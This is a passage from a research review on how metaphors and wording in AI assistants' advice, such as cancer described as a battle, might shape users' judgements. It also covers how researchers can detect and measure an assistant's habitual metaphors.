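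The right way to measure a metaphor's effect depends on what the assistant would have written otherwise. If its developer plans to train it to use plain wording, the metaphor should be compared with a literal control. If the assistant would have used another metaphor, as writers giving advice often do, the two metaphors should be compared. The user whose colleague took credit for her work, for example, might have read about a knot instead of a battle. The meta-analyses mostly compare metaphors with literal text, so they may understate the effect of choosing one metaphor over another. But that effect isn't always larger, and it could be close to zero if both metaphors shift readers' views in the same direction, as "battle" and "siege" might.

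### Cancer as a battle

People often ask assistants about illness, and among illnesses, the effects of metaphor are best documented for cancer. *The War on Prevention II* (Hauser and Schwarz, 2020) reports four experiments, mostly on people who didn't have cancer. In two of them, participants read that a woman named Susan would discuss with her doctor how to "treat her cancer" or how to "fight the cancer that has invaded and attacked her body". In the other two, participants read about Joe, who faced either a "battle against" cancer or a "journey with" it. Everyone then rated how difficult, gruelling, arduous and exhausting the experience would be, from 1 to 7.

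| Comparison | Readers | Battle | Other version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle or no metaphor | 196 | 6.18 | 5.91 | .028 |
| Battle or no metaphor | 341 | 5.95 | 5.86 | .349 |
| Battle or journey | 234 | 6.12 | 5.96 | .213 |
| Battle or journey | 200 | 6.37 | 6.01 | .002 |

The battle version got the higher rating in all four experiments, but the difference was statistically significant in only two. When Hauser and Schwarz pooled the experiments, the effect was 0.23, with a confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.35. This figure combines two comparisons. Pooling them separately gives about 0.18 for battle against no metaphor and 0.29 for battle against journey. One would expect the second effect to be larger if "journey" made the treatment sound easier, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish a difference.

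These figures may also be too high. The battle version of Susan's story called her carcinoma "malignant", a word missing from the literal version. Carcinomas are malignant by definition, but many readers wouldn't know that and might have thought her illness was worse. In Joe's case, the question asked how difficult his "battle" or his "journey" would be, so some people may have been rating the word as much as the treatment.

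In the third experiment, people also rated fatalistic statements, such as that a person who is meant to get cancer can do nothing to avoid it. Agreement averaged 2.53 out of 5 after the battle version and 2.24 after the journey version, an effect of about 0.3. Both groups disagreed on average. The result would be worrying if it held up, because people with fatalistic beliefs are less likely to go for cancer screening. However, 19% of the battle readers dropped out before this part of the survey, compared with 11% of the journey readers, so the remaining groups may have differed in other ways. The experiment also had no literal version, so "journey" may have made people less fatalistic while "battle" had no effect.

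The battle metaphor did not make people readier to see a doctor about a worrying symptom, although Hauser and Schwarz expected it to, since battles also call for vigilance. By the stricter of two measures, 33% of those who read about a battle would put off seeing a doctor, compared with 30% of those who read about a journey. Readers apparently took up the idea that battles are hard, but not the idea that one should react quickly. It is therefore risky to predict a metaphor's effect by listing everything that is true of its source.

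Some metaphors have implications that work against the writer's aims. In *The war on prevention* (2015), Hauser and Schwarz found that describing cancer as an enemy made people less willing to limit behaviour that raises their risk, and no more willing to seek monitoring or treatment. They argue that people don't associate fighting with holding back. But they also cite experiments in which hostile metaphors encouraged prevention. Describing flu as a beast, a riot, an army or a weed made people more willing to get vaccinated, and describing the sun as hostile made them more willing to wear sunscreen. The results may differ because getting vaccinated or putting on sunscreen is more like defending oneself than cutting down on alcohol is.

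The passage about Joe came from earlier experiments on how people imagine a patient's feelings. People who read about his cancer as a battle were more inclined than those who read about it as a journey to think he would feel guilty if he didn't recover, and less inclined to think he could make peace with his situation. When the passage was about depression instead of cancer, the difference was in the same direction but wasn't statistically significant.

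All of these people were judging someone else's illness or imagining one of their own. Hauser and Schwarz warn that their results may not apply to patients, some of whom take pride in being fighters. A user who has just received a diagnosis might respond differently to the word "battle".

### Ideas as light bulbs or seeds

A metaphor can also have opposite effects depending on whom it describes. Kristen Elmore and Myra Luna-Lucero studied how people judge inventions in three experiments, with 700 adults according to Fortune (2016). In one, participants read about Alan Turing's work on a forerunner of the modern computer. They considered the idea more exceptional when the text said it had appeared like a light bulb than when it said Turing had nurtured it like a seed.

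The seed metaphor made female inventors seem more like geniuses than the light bulb metaphor did, and the reverse was true for male inventors, according to the abstract quoted in Neuroscience News' *Metaphors Bias Perceptions of Scientific Discovery*. Elmore and Luna-Lucero think that a sudden flash of insight fits the stereotype of genius as male. They conclude, as quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *What's the Big Idea?*, that metaphors of effort may help people see that women are capable of innovative ideas too.

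If a test of an assistant averaged its results over male and female inventors, these effects could cancel out, making the metaphor appear to have no effect. The same could happen with disputes at work if, for instance, a battle metaphor made users more willing to confront a junior colleague but less willing to confront their manager.

### Extending the metaphor

Metaphors seem to have more influence when the recommended action continues them, as the work on crime suggested. *Extended Metaphors are Very Persuasive*, by Thibodeau, Berretta and Iyiewuare, reports the widest test, which covered ten issues, including crime, housing, education and a medical mistake. Each of 988 people read about all ten issues, each described with one of two metaphors or none, and chose between two answers to a question about each issue. A separate group of 99 people had already confirmed that each answer suited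 one of the metaphors.

When the answers were in plain language, 51.3% of choices matched the metaphor, compared with the 50% expected if it had no effect. This equals a gap of about three percentage points between the two metaphors. When each answer continued the metaphor it suited, such as using education reform to "treat" crime after crime was described as a virus, 54.9% of choices matched, a gap of about ten points. When the researchers swapped the wording, so that more street patrols would "treat" the virus, 50.1% matched.

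If people had simply preferred answers that sounded like the question, the swapped wording should have reduced matching choices about as much as the suitable wording increased them, to below 48%. It reduced them by only about one percentage point, which suggests that the meaning also mattered.

How far this applies to other metaphors is less certain. The advantage of extended wording over plain wording was clear when Thibodeau and colleagues analysed individual answers, but when they averaged the answers for each issue and compared the ten averages, no pair of conditions differed significantly. The extra wording also made almost no difference for five of the issues. For the other five, where it clearly suited only one of the metaphors, 58.9% of choices matched the metaphor.

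Two other sources suggest the opposite. *Communicating telecom fraud risk in anti-telefraud messages* describes two experiments that compared war, disease and literal wording in warnings about loan fraud. The 547 people in one experiment read messages with several metaphorical expressions, and the 604 in the other read shorter messages with a single metaphorical word. Only the short messages had any effect. Sopory and Dillard's meta-analysis also found the largest effect, an r of .42, for metaphors that were not extended, but these metaphors were new to readers, came early in the message and described a familiar target as well.

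That correlation corresponds to a d of about 0.9, which would make metaphor one of the most powerful known tools of persuasion. It is probably an overestimate, because Sopory and Dillard tested seven features that might change the effect, and selecting for several at once leaves fewer studies and makes the estimate more susceptible to chance.

These findings conflict less than they appear to, because an "extended" metaphor can be one repeated throughout the description of a problem or one carried over into the proposed solution. There is little evidence that repetition makes the effect larger, and the experiments with longer and longer crime reports also found at most a weak trend. The evidence is better for carrying the metaphor into the solution.

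### Novelty

Direct tests don't support the idea that fresh metaphors are more persuasive, although Sopory and Dillard's result suggests it. In *Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support*, Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong (2022) wrote an opinion article urging the United Nations to intervene in a conflict between two fictional countries. They warned that the whole region would be "trapped" in war (a conventional metaphor), "entangled" in it (a novel one) or "involved" in it (the literal control), depending on the version. Four other phrases varied in the same way.

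In the first two experiments, with 331 and 301 people, neither conventional nor novel metaphors had a reliable effect on support for sending troops. In the third, which was preregistered and had 608 people, agreement on a seven-point scale averaged 5.38 with conventional metaphors, 5.36 with literal wording and 4.89 with novel metaphors. The novel metaphors made the article less persuasive by about 0.36 standard deviations.

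Ahrens and colleagues put more emphasis on an indirect effect, in which novel metaphors made the text seem fresher, readers who found it fresher liked it more, and those who liked it more supported the policy more. But support still fell overall in the third experiment, and the overall change is what would matter to someone making a decision. Readers also rated the "novel" metaphors only 4.42 out of 7 for novelty, compared with 3.96 for the conventional ones. The drop in agreement may have more to do with those five phrases than with new metaphors in general.

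Making a text clearer or more enjoyable doesn't necessarily make it more persuasive. In *Exploring metaphor's communicative effects in reasoning on vaccination*, metaphors changed how understandable people found arguments about vaccination but had no detectable effect on whether they agreed (p = .956). But the experiment needed about 196 people to detect an effect of roughly 0.46, so it could easily have missed an effect of the usual size.

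### What readers already think and know

Flusberg and colleagues expect a metaphor to work best when readers know the source well and can easily see how it applies to the target. It is hard to predict who will respond, but readers' existing opinions also seem to matter. Republicans' views on crime, for example, stayed much the same whichever metaphor they read.

Gaele, Okonski and Martinez-Cruz tested war metaphors for climate change on Democrats and Republicans, measuring their attitudes before and after reading. According to Lancaster University's *The climate battle in America*, the metaphors made both groups more anxious, especially Republicans, but Democrats were more likely to change their attitudes and become more willing to act. A metaphor can evidently alarm people without changing what they are prepared to do, so measuring only emotion would have wrongly suggested that the metaphors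 influenced Republicans more.

*Does the COVID-19 war metaphor influence reasoning?* found that, overall, military metaphors didn't make people favour more warlike options, although many journalists and academics had feared that talk of a war on the virus would lead people to support coercive measures. The metaphors did seem to influence some people, depending on their political preferences and reading habits. Results like this need repeating before anyone relies on them, because researchers who find no overall effect and then divide people in several ways will sometimes find one in a subgroup by chance.

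The evidence on whether prior knowledge weakens metaphor effects is thinner and inconsistent. In the fraud experiments, among people who had never encountered fraud, the war metaphor made it seem more serious than literal wording did. This fits the idea that metaphors matter most when people have little else to go on. But in the experiments on how Joe would feel, people who had experienced cancer themselves or through someone close to them responded to the metaphors as much as everyone else did.

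Someone asking an assistant about a dispute with her own colleague knows far more about it than participants knew about an invented city or war, which could make her harder to influence. She may also already think of the dispute in the assistant's terms. Hauser and Schwarz point out that if a metaphor is constantly on people's minds, repeating it will have no visible effect because it only brings up an idea they already have. If that is right, an assistant's battle metaphor would have little effect on users who already feel they are in a fight, and more on those who haven't yet decided what kind of problem they have.

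## Finding out which metaphors an assistant uses by habit

To find an assistant's habitual metaphors, a researcher has to collect its answers on a topic, mark the metaphors, group them by source and check whether human advisers use the same ones as often. Even regular users' strong impressions of an assistant's favourite metaphors may be wrong, because people remember a striking phrase more easily than the answers that lacked it. No published study appears to have done all of this with a current assistant's advice, though linguists and AI researchers have tested most of the steps separately.

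### Collecting the answers

The questions should cover topics where users have to make decisions, such as illness, conflict, money, careers and software, and each should offer real alternatives. A user might ask whether to start a treatment or wait, pay off a loan or invest, accept a job in another city, or repair an old program or rewrite it.

Test questions shouldn't ask for a metaphor, because a comparison that a model produces on request may never appear in its advice. They also shouldn't supply one. For example, "My colleague presented my analysis as his own" is better than "My colleague stole my work", which already describes him as a thief. To measure how much the assistant follows its users' metaphors, a researcher can ask the same question again with the word "battle" in it. If half of the answers then mention a battle, compared with one in twenty before, the assistant is mostly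 repeating the user's metaphor. In records of real conversations, researchers should separately count answers that follow a user's own metaphor.

Every question needs several wordings, because a single wording could make a habit look stronger or weaker than it is. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics. With a plain request, 48% of the answers they could classify expressed the most common idea for the topic. The most effective rewordings, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, lowered the share to about 35%. Answers to one wording also tend to resemble each other, so ten wordings with 20 answers each are more informative than one wording with 200.

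The answers should come from the product people use, because companies often add instructions that users don't see. Even a short instruction can have a large effect. In *Unlikely Storyteller*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o3-mini reply to 1,000 questions from Chinese medical consultations. Adding a paragraph that encouraged storytelling and empathy increased the number of analogies, metaphors and miniature stories from about 12 to about 3,700 per 1,000 replies, roughly a 300-fold increase.

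Researchers also need to save the answers and record the date, since a company can change a model without changing its name. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Xiaomi released a model and three days later replaced it with a less repetitive version under the same name.

### Marking the metaphors

Linguists usually look for metaphors word by word. The Pragglejaz Group (2007), a team of metaphor researchers, published the original procedure, and Steen, Dorst and colleagues (2019), in *MIPVU*, set out an extended version. For most words, a coder goes through four checks:

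1. Establish what the word means in this context.
2. Look for a more basic meaning that it has elsewhere. Basic meanings tend to be more concrete, more precise, older or connected with the body, but they aren't always more common.
3. Decide whether the two meanings are distinct enough.
4. Decide whether some similarity relates them.

If the word passes the last three checks, the coder marks it as metaphorical. Take the sentence "You're in a fight over credit", from the battle answer about the dispute at work:

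| Word | Meaning here | More basic meaning | Similarity | Metaphorical? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | taking part in | inside a place or container | an activity is like a place one can enter | yes |
| fight | a disagreement | people physically attacking each other | each side tries to beat the other | yes |
| over | about | above | the subject is like something beneath the dispute | yes |
| credit | recognition for work | arguably none | none needed | probably not |

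None of the words "you", "are" and "a" has a more basic meaning that matters here. The manual has further steps for similes, pronouns that refer back to a metaphor, signals such as "like", and newly coined words.

The procedure marks three of the seven words, but only "fight" could plausibly affect what the user does. "In" and "over" are dead metaphors, which speakers use without thinking of containers or height. They are so common that they would far outnumber metaphors like "fight" in the count. Reijnierse, Burgers and colleagues (2019), in *Metaphor in communication*, examined 24,762 metaphorical words that coders had found with this method in news, fiction, academic writing and conversation. Only 4.36% were potentially deliberate, meaning that the text itself refers to the source, as "life is like a box of chocolates" refers to chocolates. Since about 13% of all the words were metaphorical,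 1,000 words of text would contain roughly 130 metaphorical words, about six of them potentially deliberate.

Counting only those six would probably miss too much. Reijnierse and colleagues analysed texts rather than readers' reactions, and the reading experiments described earlier suggest that a stock phrase can still bring its source to mind. A reasonable compromise is to leave out prepositions and similar words, keep stock metaphors such as "fight", and note whether the answer extends them.

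It also makes sense to count phrases instead of words. *Metaphor identification using large language models* (Fuoli, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bereaved parent who described being "forcibly thrown into this awful universe" of misery. A word-by-word coder would mark "thrown", "universe" and perhaps "forcibly", but the parent was describing a single scene. "Your strongest weapon" also contains two metaphorical words but gives the reader only one comparison to reason with.

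### Using a model as the coder

Few research teams could mark the metaphors in thousands of answers by hand, so a language model will usually have to do most of the marking. Fuoli and colleagues tested ten models on 94 film reviews in which people had already marked 2,599 metaphorical expressions. They scored each model with F1, which combines the share of its marks that were correct with the share of the metaphors it found, and where a perfect score is 1.

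The best median score was 0.79, from a version of GPT-4.1 mini that the researchers had trained on 80% of the reviews and tested on the rest. Without extra training, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.76 when its instructions included examples with explanations, and 0.73 with no examples. If a model scoring 0.79 missed metaphors as often as it marked them wrongly, it would miss about a fifth of the metaphors, and about a fifth of its marks would be wrong. Today's models may well do better, but advice differs from film reviews, so a new study still has to check its model's labels against people's.

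Coding mistakes distort the comparison most when they affect one group of texts more than the other. If the coder recognises metaphors more easily in an assistant's polished prose than in hurried forum posts, the assistant will appear to have habits it doesn't have. People should therefore check random samples of both without knowing who wrote which. Wang and colleagues did this with 300 replies from doctors and o3-mini, after a model had provisionally coded them.

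*Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025) had to use human coders because Claude and GPT-4o kept confusing similes with metaphors. That mistake matters less for this purpose, because "this is a battle" and "this is like a battle" have the same source, and the German study of crime as a virus or a beast found no overall difference between the two forms.

### Grouping them and measuring concentration

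"Weapon", "choose your ground" and "hold your fire" all express one comparison. *Discovering Conceptual Metaphors Across Topics and Media Types* (2026) calls such a comparison a conceptual metaphor. A model can group expressions by matching each one to a source from a fixed list. In *Not all ANIMALs are equal* (2026), the model receives a metaphor and the sentence it came from, and must choose one source from the list.

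The list of metaphor categories affects the result. A category as broad as "movement" would combine "the road to recovery" with "falling prices", while very narrow categories would separate a battle from a siege. Grouping metaphors that favour the same actions is more useful for a study of users' decisions. Battles and sieges belong together because both involve defeating an enemy, which a knot does not.

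A researcher can then calculate how concentrated the sources are. If p is each source's share of the metaphors for a topic, the effective number of metaphors is:

effective number = 1 / Σp²

Σ means adding up the squares of all the shares. This sum is the chance that two metaphors picked at random have the same source. If an assistant draws on three sources with shares of 90%, 5% and 5%, the sum is 0.81 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.815, and the effective number is about 1.2, close to that of an assistant with only one source.

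| Shares of the sources | Σp² | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 0.815 | 1.2 |
| 50%, 50% | 0.500 | 2.0 |
| 70%, and six sources with 5% each | 0.505 | 2.0 |
| five sources with 20% each | 0.200 | 5.0 |

Different patterns can produce the same effective number, as the middle rows show, so a report should also name the most common source and give its share. It should also say how many answers contain any metaphor for the topic. If 27 of the 30 metaphors in 1,000 answers are battles, the effective number is close to 1, but over 97% of users never see a battle metaphor.

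### Time as a river

The best-known evidence that models favour the same metaphors is in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and collected 50 answers from each. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and plotted the results in two dimensions. The answers formed a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

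Jiang and colleagues also measured how similar a model's answers were when it received the same question repeatedly. Across 100 open-ended questions, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, while answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. They warned that people who keep reading such similar text might come to think more alike.

In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined this evidence using 2,150 answers about time that Jiang and colleagues had given them. The answers came from 43 models, a different set from the 25 in the plot. A language model labelled what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of the answers, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. So the models had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, and the second group in the plot was much less important than it looked.

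Schaeffer and colleagues then collected 750 answers from 15 models, and 80.5% of them mentioned a river. But 132 answers, mostly from five of the models, listed several metaphors instead of choosing one. The effective number of metaphors was 6.2 with these lists included and 1.9 without them. These figures come from an entropy-based formula, which gives more weight to rare sources than 1/Σp² does. With 1/Σp², the same data give about 3.6 and 1.4. Results from different formulas aren't comparable, and studies should count lists of options separately from the metaphors an assistant adopts in its own advice.

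Time was also an unusually favourable example. Of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, it produced the least varied answers within individual models and the third least varied across the pooled models. The other topics included love, ambition and food. None of them called for a decision, so we can learn little about advice on debt or surgery from even the more varied results.

The similarity scores are high partly because answers to the same question share a subject, a language and usually a length. A river metaphor and a thief metaphor can score highly even though they express different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question, between 20% and 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8 under a setting meant to increase variety. Some of the sameness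 is therefore real, but the comparison with unrelated questions exaggerated it.

We can fairly conclude that many models, when asked for a metaphor about time, usually write about a river. The evidence doesn't establish that assistants rely on one or two metaphors for every topic, or that they would use the river in advice about a deadline. It also can't show that models are less varied than people, because neither team had a set of human answers to compare. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and most people might choose it too. To find out, Schaeffer and colleagues paid people to write answers in a small pilot study, but didn't use them because they suspected that most came from language models.

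### Comparing the assistant with human advisers

Suppose an assistant describes a dispute as a battle in 120 of 200 answers, and human advisers do so in 40 of 200. The gap is 40 percentage points, with a margin of error of about nine points if all the answers are independent. Researchers should decide in advance how large a gap would count as evidence of a habit.

The assistant's answers should be compared with answers from many people, representing the full range of advisers its users might otherwise consult. One advice columnist might use battle metaphors as often as the assistant does, but another might prefer knots or journeys, so people with different advisers would hear different metaphors. A very popular assistant could replace that variety with its own habitual metaphors.

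Genre can distort the comparison. *Metaphor in usage* reports that metaphorical words make up 18.5% of academic texts, 16.4% of news, 11.7% of fiction and 7.7% of conversation. An assistant that writes like a journalist would seem to use metaphors heavily compared with people chatting in a forum, even if it used no more of them than journalists do. Advice written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is a safer source for comparison than new answers from paid volunteers, because no chatbot of that kind could have written it.

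People and assistants may also recommend different things. According to *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), human relationship advice online contains about five times as much language urging action as language validating feelings. In advice from language models, validating language is about four times as common. People who tell someone to leave a partner may use more words about escape, whatever their usual metaphors are. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing only answers that recommend the same action.

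Mao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Metaphorical Cognition in ChatGPT and Human Minds*, used an automatic tool to find metaphors in human and ChatGPT answers to the same 24,058 questions. For each finance question, ChatGPT's text contained about 11 metaphors and the human text about nine. For each general question, ChatGPT's text contained seven and the human text 19. These counts are not adjusted for text length, so they don't show whether ChatGPT or the humans used metaphors more densely.

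The kinds of metaphor differed most in medicine, where ChatGPT's ten most common pairings of target and source included none of people's top ten. In the other fields, the two lists shared four or five. This is weaker evidence of distinct habits than it seems, because the tool's categories were extremely abstract. For example, one pairing that was common in ChatGPT's medical answers and rare in people's was "decision-making is cognition", which gives a patient no reason to prefer one treatment over another. The study also used an early version of ChatGPT, and reviewers judged 44 of the 263 tool-generated pairings they checked to be wrong.

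Wang and colleagues looked for more noticeable comparisons and found hardly any. The doctors in their study used only about 31 per 1,000 replies, though that was more than twice as many as o3-mini used without special instructions. Mao and colleagues had found that both people and ChatGPT used more than two metaphors per medical question. The studies covered different languages and consultations, but most of the gap is probably because Mao and colleagues' tool counted every metaphorical word it detected, including stock ones. If current assistants resemble o3-mini, they may use few noticeable medical metaphors unless prompted to.

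The doctors drew their comparisons from food, clothes, balloons and insects, often after a patient had asked several follow-up questions or become anxious. The model's few analogies were more formulaic and mostly described what something looked like. A study that collects only an assistant's first reply could therefore miss metaphors that appear later in a conversation, when the user is confused or worried.

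Studies of other features of advice give mixed results on how much AI models differ from people. *"It is important to consult" a linguist* found that ChatGPT and human experts used broadly similar verb patterns in medical and financial advice. But in *ELEPHANT* (2025), which compared answers to personal questions, the models' answers were closer than people's to stock advice such as practising self-care, seeing a professional, talking openly and breathing deeply. Mistral's model was the closest to this advice and Google's Gemini the furthest from it. Neither study counted metaphors, but researchers could mark them in the same answers.

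Models can also differ in their figures of speech. In the study of Persian literary texts, GPT-4.1 used similes in all 100 of its texts and used the most figures of speech overall, while DeepSeek-R1 made more balanced use of contrast and exaggeration. Stories and poems encourage figurative language, so these results are a poor guide to how the models would write about a mortgage. They do suggest that researchers shouldn't assume the habits they find in one assistant are shared by others.

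### Verbal tics and metaphors that organise advice

Some phrases an assistant overuses won't affect anyone's decision. Wu and colleagues define a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the text needs at that point. For example, some OpenAI models mentioned goblins in answers on unrelated topics. *Antislop* (2025) compared 67 models with human writing and found that "flickered" was among the most overused words in 98.5% of the models and "casting long shadows" was among the most overused phrases in 28.4%.

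A verbal tic can also be a metaphor. "Delve", which language models are known to overuse, originally meant "dig", so a coder following MIPVU might well mark it as a metaphor. But when an assistant offers to delve into someone's finances, the word doesn't imply anything about whether they should pay off a loan or invest.

To tell a verbal tic from a metaphor that shapes the answer, a researcher can first check whether the expression appears across unrelated topics, as tics do. This isn't enough by itself, because an assistant might describe illness, debt and office disputes all as battles, and the metaphor could matter in each case. The researcher can also replace the phrase with plain words and reread the answer. If "delve into" becomes "look at", the rest of the advice still makes sense. But if "fight" is replaced in the answer about the dispute at work, the "weapon" and the decision about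 whether to "strike now" no longer fit, because the metaphor runs through the whole passage.

Finally, coders who haven't seen the assistant's recommendation can write down what the metaphor implies for the user's options. If they independently agree that it favours one option, the metaphor is worth testing on readers. Coders would probably agree about "technical debt", programmers' usual term for shortcuts in code that will cause work later, because people ought to repay debts. An assistant that used the term whenever someone asked about rewriting an old program might be steering them towards the rewrite. But programmers also use the term constantly, so it may not be the assistant's own habit.

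## What is known about assistants' wording and users' judgements

No published experiment appears to have changed only the metaphor an assistant uses for someone's problem and then measured what that person decided. The closest indirect evidence is a classroom test of analogies written by a language model, followed by an experiment in which a chatbot worded the same choice in different ways. A 2026 study of medical exam questions directly examines the wording of AI answers, but it is weaker evidence because its human participants never read the same information in two wordings. Biased writing assistants and persuasive chatbots have clearly changed people's views, but they are the weakest evidence about metaphor because they also supplied arguments.

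A few other studies resemble the missing experiment but test something different. In *Love is as Complex as Math* (2020), a chatbot expressed an idea either as a comparison ("Heart is shining like a diamond") or literally ("Heart is shining"). This is the right contrast, but the study measured three annotators' ratings of the sentences. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) measured users' reactions, but the metaphors described the chatbot itself. For example, some people read that the bot was modelled on a "shrewd travel executive" and then rated its warmth and competence.

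Baek et al. (2025) advise travel marketers to word AI-generated recommendations in ways that evoke stronger imagery, which metaphors often do. Such wording might sell holidays, but making a destination sound attractive is different from changing how someone understands a problem.

### Analogies in a science test

Shao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Scientific Concepts*, gave pupils at a Chinese high school 20 multiple-choice questions about four scientific ideas they hadn't studied. Half the pupils could refer to textbook explanations. The rest had the same explanations, each preceded by an analogy from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The analysis covered 44 pupils, 22 in each group.

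Pupils who had the analogies scored higher in biology (p = .042) but showed no clear difference in physics, where one of the two analogies was wrong. They were also more confident in both subjects, though confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy. On wave-particle duality, for instance, the analogy made pupils surer of their answers but not detectably more accurate.

One biology question suggests how an analogy can mislead. The textbook explained that some immune cells recognise an invader, while others, called plasma cells, release antibodies against it. The analogy covered the antibodies but not the recognition. The share of correct answers was 27 percentage points lower among pupils who had the analogy, and some of them chose the answer that plasma cells recognise the invader. Two of the four pupils interviewed from this group said they read the analogy first and didn't go back to the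 textbook if the answer seemed clear. This fits well with Lakoff and Johnson's idea that a metaphor hides part of its target. But the difference amounts to only six pupils on one of 20 questions, so it may be chance.

The study also didn't compare the analogies with literal summaries. Pupils found the biology explanations long and used the analogies to get an overview, so a short summary in plain words might have helped them just as much. Because the questions had correct answers, the results can't show whether an analogy would change someone's preferences.

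### The same choice in different words

Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, tested whether well-known framing effects still occur in a conversation with a chatbot. One problem was a version of the disease problem, in which the wording emphasises either lives saved or lives lost. Another gave the distance to a restaurant in miles or in minutes. Before choosing, some people answered easy yes-or-no questions, while others had to compare several artists' pay and ratings and remember the details.

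After the easy conversation, the wording of the disease problem had no clear effect. If choices were otherwise evenly split, the difference would be about 10 percentage points, which could be due to chance in groups of this size. After the demanding conversation, it would be about 36 points (p = .001). Miles and minutes made no clear difference after either conversation.

In a third problem, people chose between a car and public transport, with or without a message about sustainability. The message had a clear effect only after the demanding conversation. But it gives people a reason to choose public transport, so this problem tests content as well as wording.

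Pilli and Nallur conclude that a complex conversation makes people more susceptible to framing. This would matter for assistants, because people often consult them about complicated problems. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because each group had only about 46 people and the published 95% confidence intervals are about half as wide as they should be for groups of that size. Directly comparing the framing effects after easy and demanding conversations gives p-values of about .07 for the disease problem and .24 for the transport problem.

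The experiment shows that a chatbot's wording of a choice can change the decision, at least under some conditions. But none of the problems used a metaphor, and metaphors usually have much smaller effects than describing outcomes as lives saved or lives lost. An experiment with groups of 46 would almost certainly fail to detect an effect of the usual size for metaphors.

### Rhetorical misalignment

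In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) use the term "rhetorical misalignment" for cases where an answer with accurate facts leads to a bad decision because of how it is worded. They define it by comparing what people achieve with what they could have achieved if they had used the model's information perfectly.

Suppose a doctor would choose the right treatment for 60 patients out of 100 on her own. With perfect use of an assistant's information she would get 80 right, and after reading its answer she actually gets 75 right. The information was worth 20 patients to her, but she gained only 15. Cheng and colleagues count the other five as the loss from rhetorical misalignment:

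loss = R* − R

R* is the average payoff from using the information rationally, and R is the average payoff people get when they read it in the assistant's words.

This definition is flawed because the wording may not have caused the loss. A tired doctor might have made the same five mistakes however the assistant had phrased the information. To blame the wording, researchers would have to show that she does better when she reads the same information phrased differently.

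#### The study with people

Cheng and colleagues recruited 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience, and collected 939 answers to questions from the US medical licensing exam. For each question, participants gave an answer, read an analysis by one of eight models and could then change their answer. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. Averaged across the eight models, 2.81% of cases changed from right to wrong, while about 17% changed from wrong to right. The rate of changes from right to wrong ranged from zero with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 6.6% with a small open model.

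These figures don't separate the effects of wording from those of content. The analyses contained facts, reasoning and usually a recommended answer, and no group read the same material in neutral language. Some of the harm came from models being wrong, which happened in 35% of cases. People who started with the right answer abandoned it 10.3% of the time when the model was wrong and 5.6% of the time when it was right. The 5.6% is harder to explain. Wording may have contributed, but people might also have misread the analysis or had second thoughts, and no group reconsidered its answers without reading an analysis.

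Participants' explanations don't settle the question either. Participants wrote them after learning the correct answer, so hindsight could have influenced what they said. In 58.9% of the coded explanations, people had deferred to the AI as a reliable or expert source, and that deference may have had little to do with its phrasing.

Other explanations were about what the model had told people. One person gave up a correct answer about cervical cancer after reading that the virus disrupts the cell cycle. Another switched because the model suggested that a patient who reported hearing well might have undiagnosed hearing loss. Cheng and colleagues interpret these as signs of anchoring (fixing on one prominent detail) and loss aversion. But both people were responding to a claim, and might have done the same if the model had worded it differently.

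It is hard to change wording without changing the meaning, even in the example that introduces the study. "70% of patients improve" and "30% of patients experience adverse effects" give different information, because a patient can fail to improve without having any adverse effects, but Cheng and colleagues describe them as two ways of presenting identical data.

#### The study with simulated readers

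To hold the information constant, Cheng and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro analyse each question, then broke the analysis into separate claims and rewrote these in neutral language. Each of the eight models then wrote its own version from the same claims. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, simulated the readers. It answered every question when told to weigh the evidence rationally, and again when told to reason with typical human biases.

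The table gives the results for four of the models. The gap is the share of questions that only the rational reader got right, minus the share that only the biased reader got right. It is slightly different from one accuracy figure minus the other.

| Model that wrote the text | Rational reader correct | Biased reader correct | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 92.3% | 91.9% | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.6% | 94.2% | −0.3 |
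| Llama-3.3-70B | 85.1% | 84.8% | 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.1% | 74.0% | 6.4 |

On 363 questions, the gap is about two questions for GPT-5.1 and about 23 for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. When the models wrote their own analyses from scratch, the gap grew to 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and stayed at 6.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the gaps in the controlled test to language, since every model started from the same claims. But the rational reader's accuracy also fell, from over 92% with GPT-5.1's text to 80% with Llama-3.1-8B's. If both texts had conveyed the same information, a truly rational reader should have done equally well with either. Llama-3.1-8B may have omitted or garbled some claims, in which case the comparison again fails to separate wording from content.

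The main results also lack a score for the neutral restatement, the obvious control. If the biased reader had done six points worse than the rational one even with neutral text, the gap would come from the instruction to be biased. This is possible because the instruction had a strong effect. A model labelled the biased reader's reasoning as anchored in 94% of cases, compared with 1.6% for the rational reader. Real clinicians are unlikely to be so extreme.

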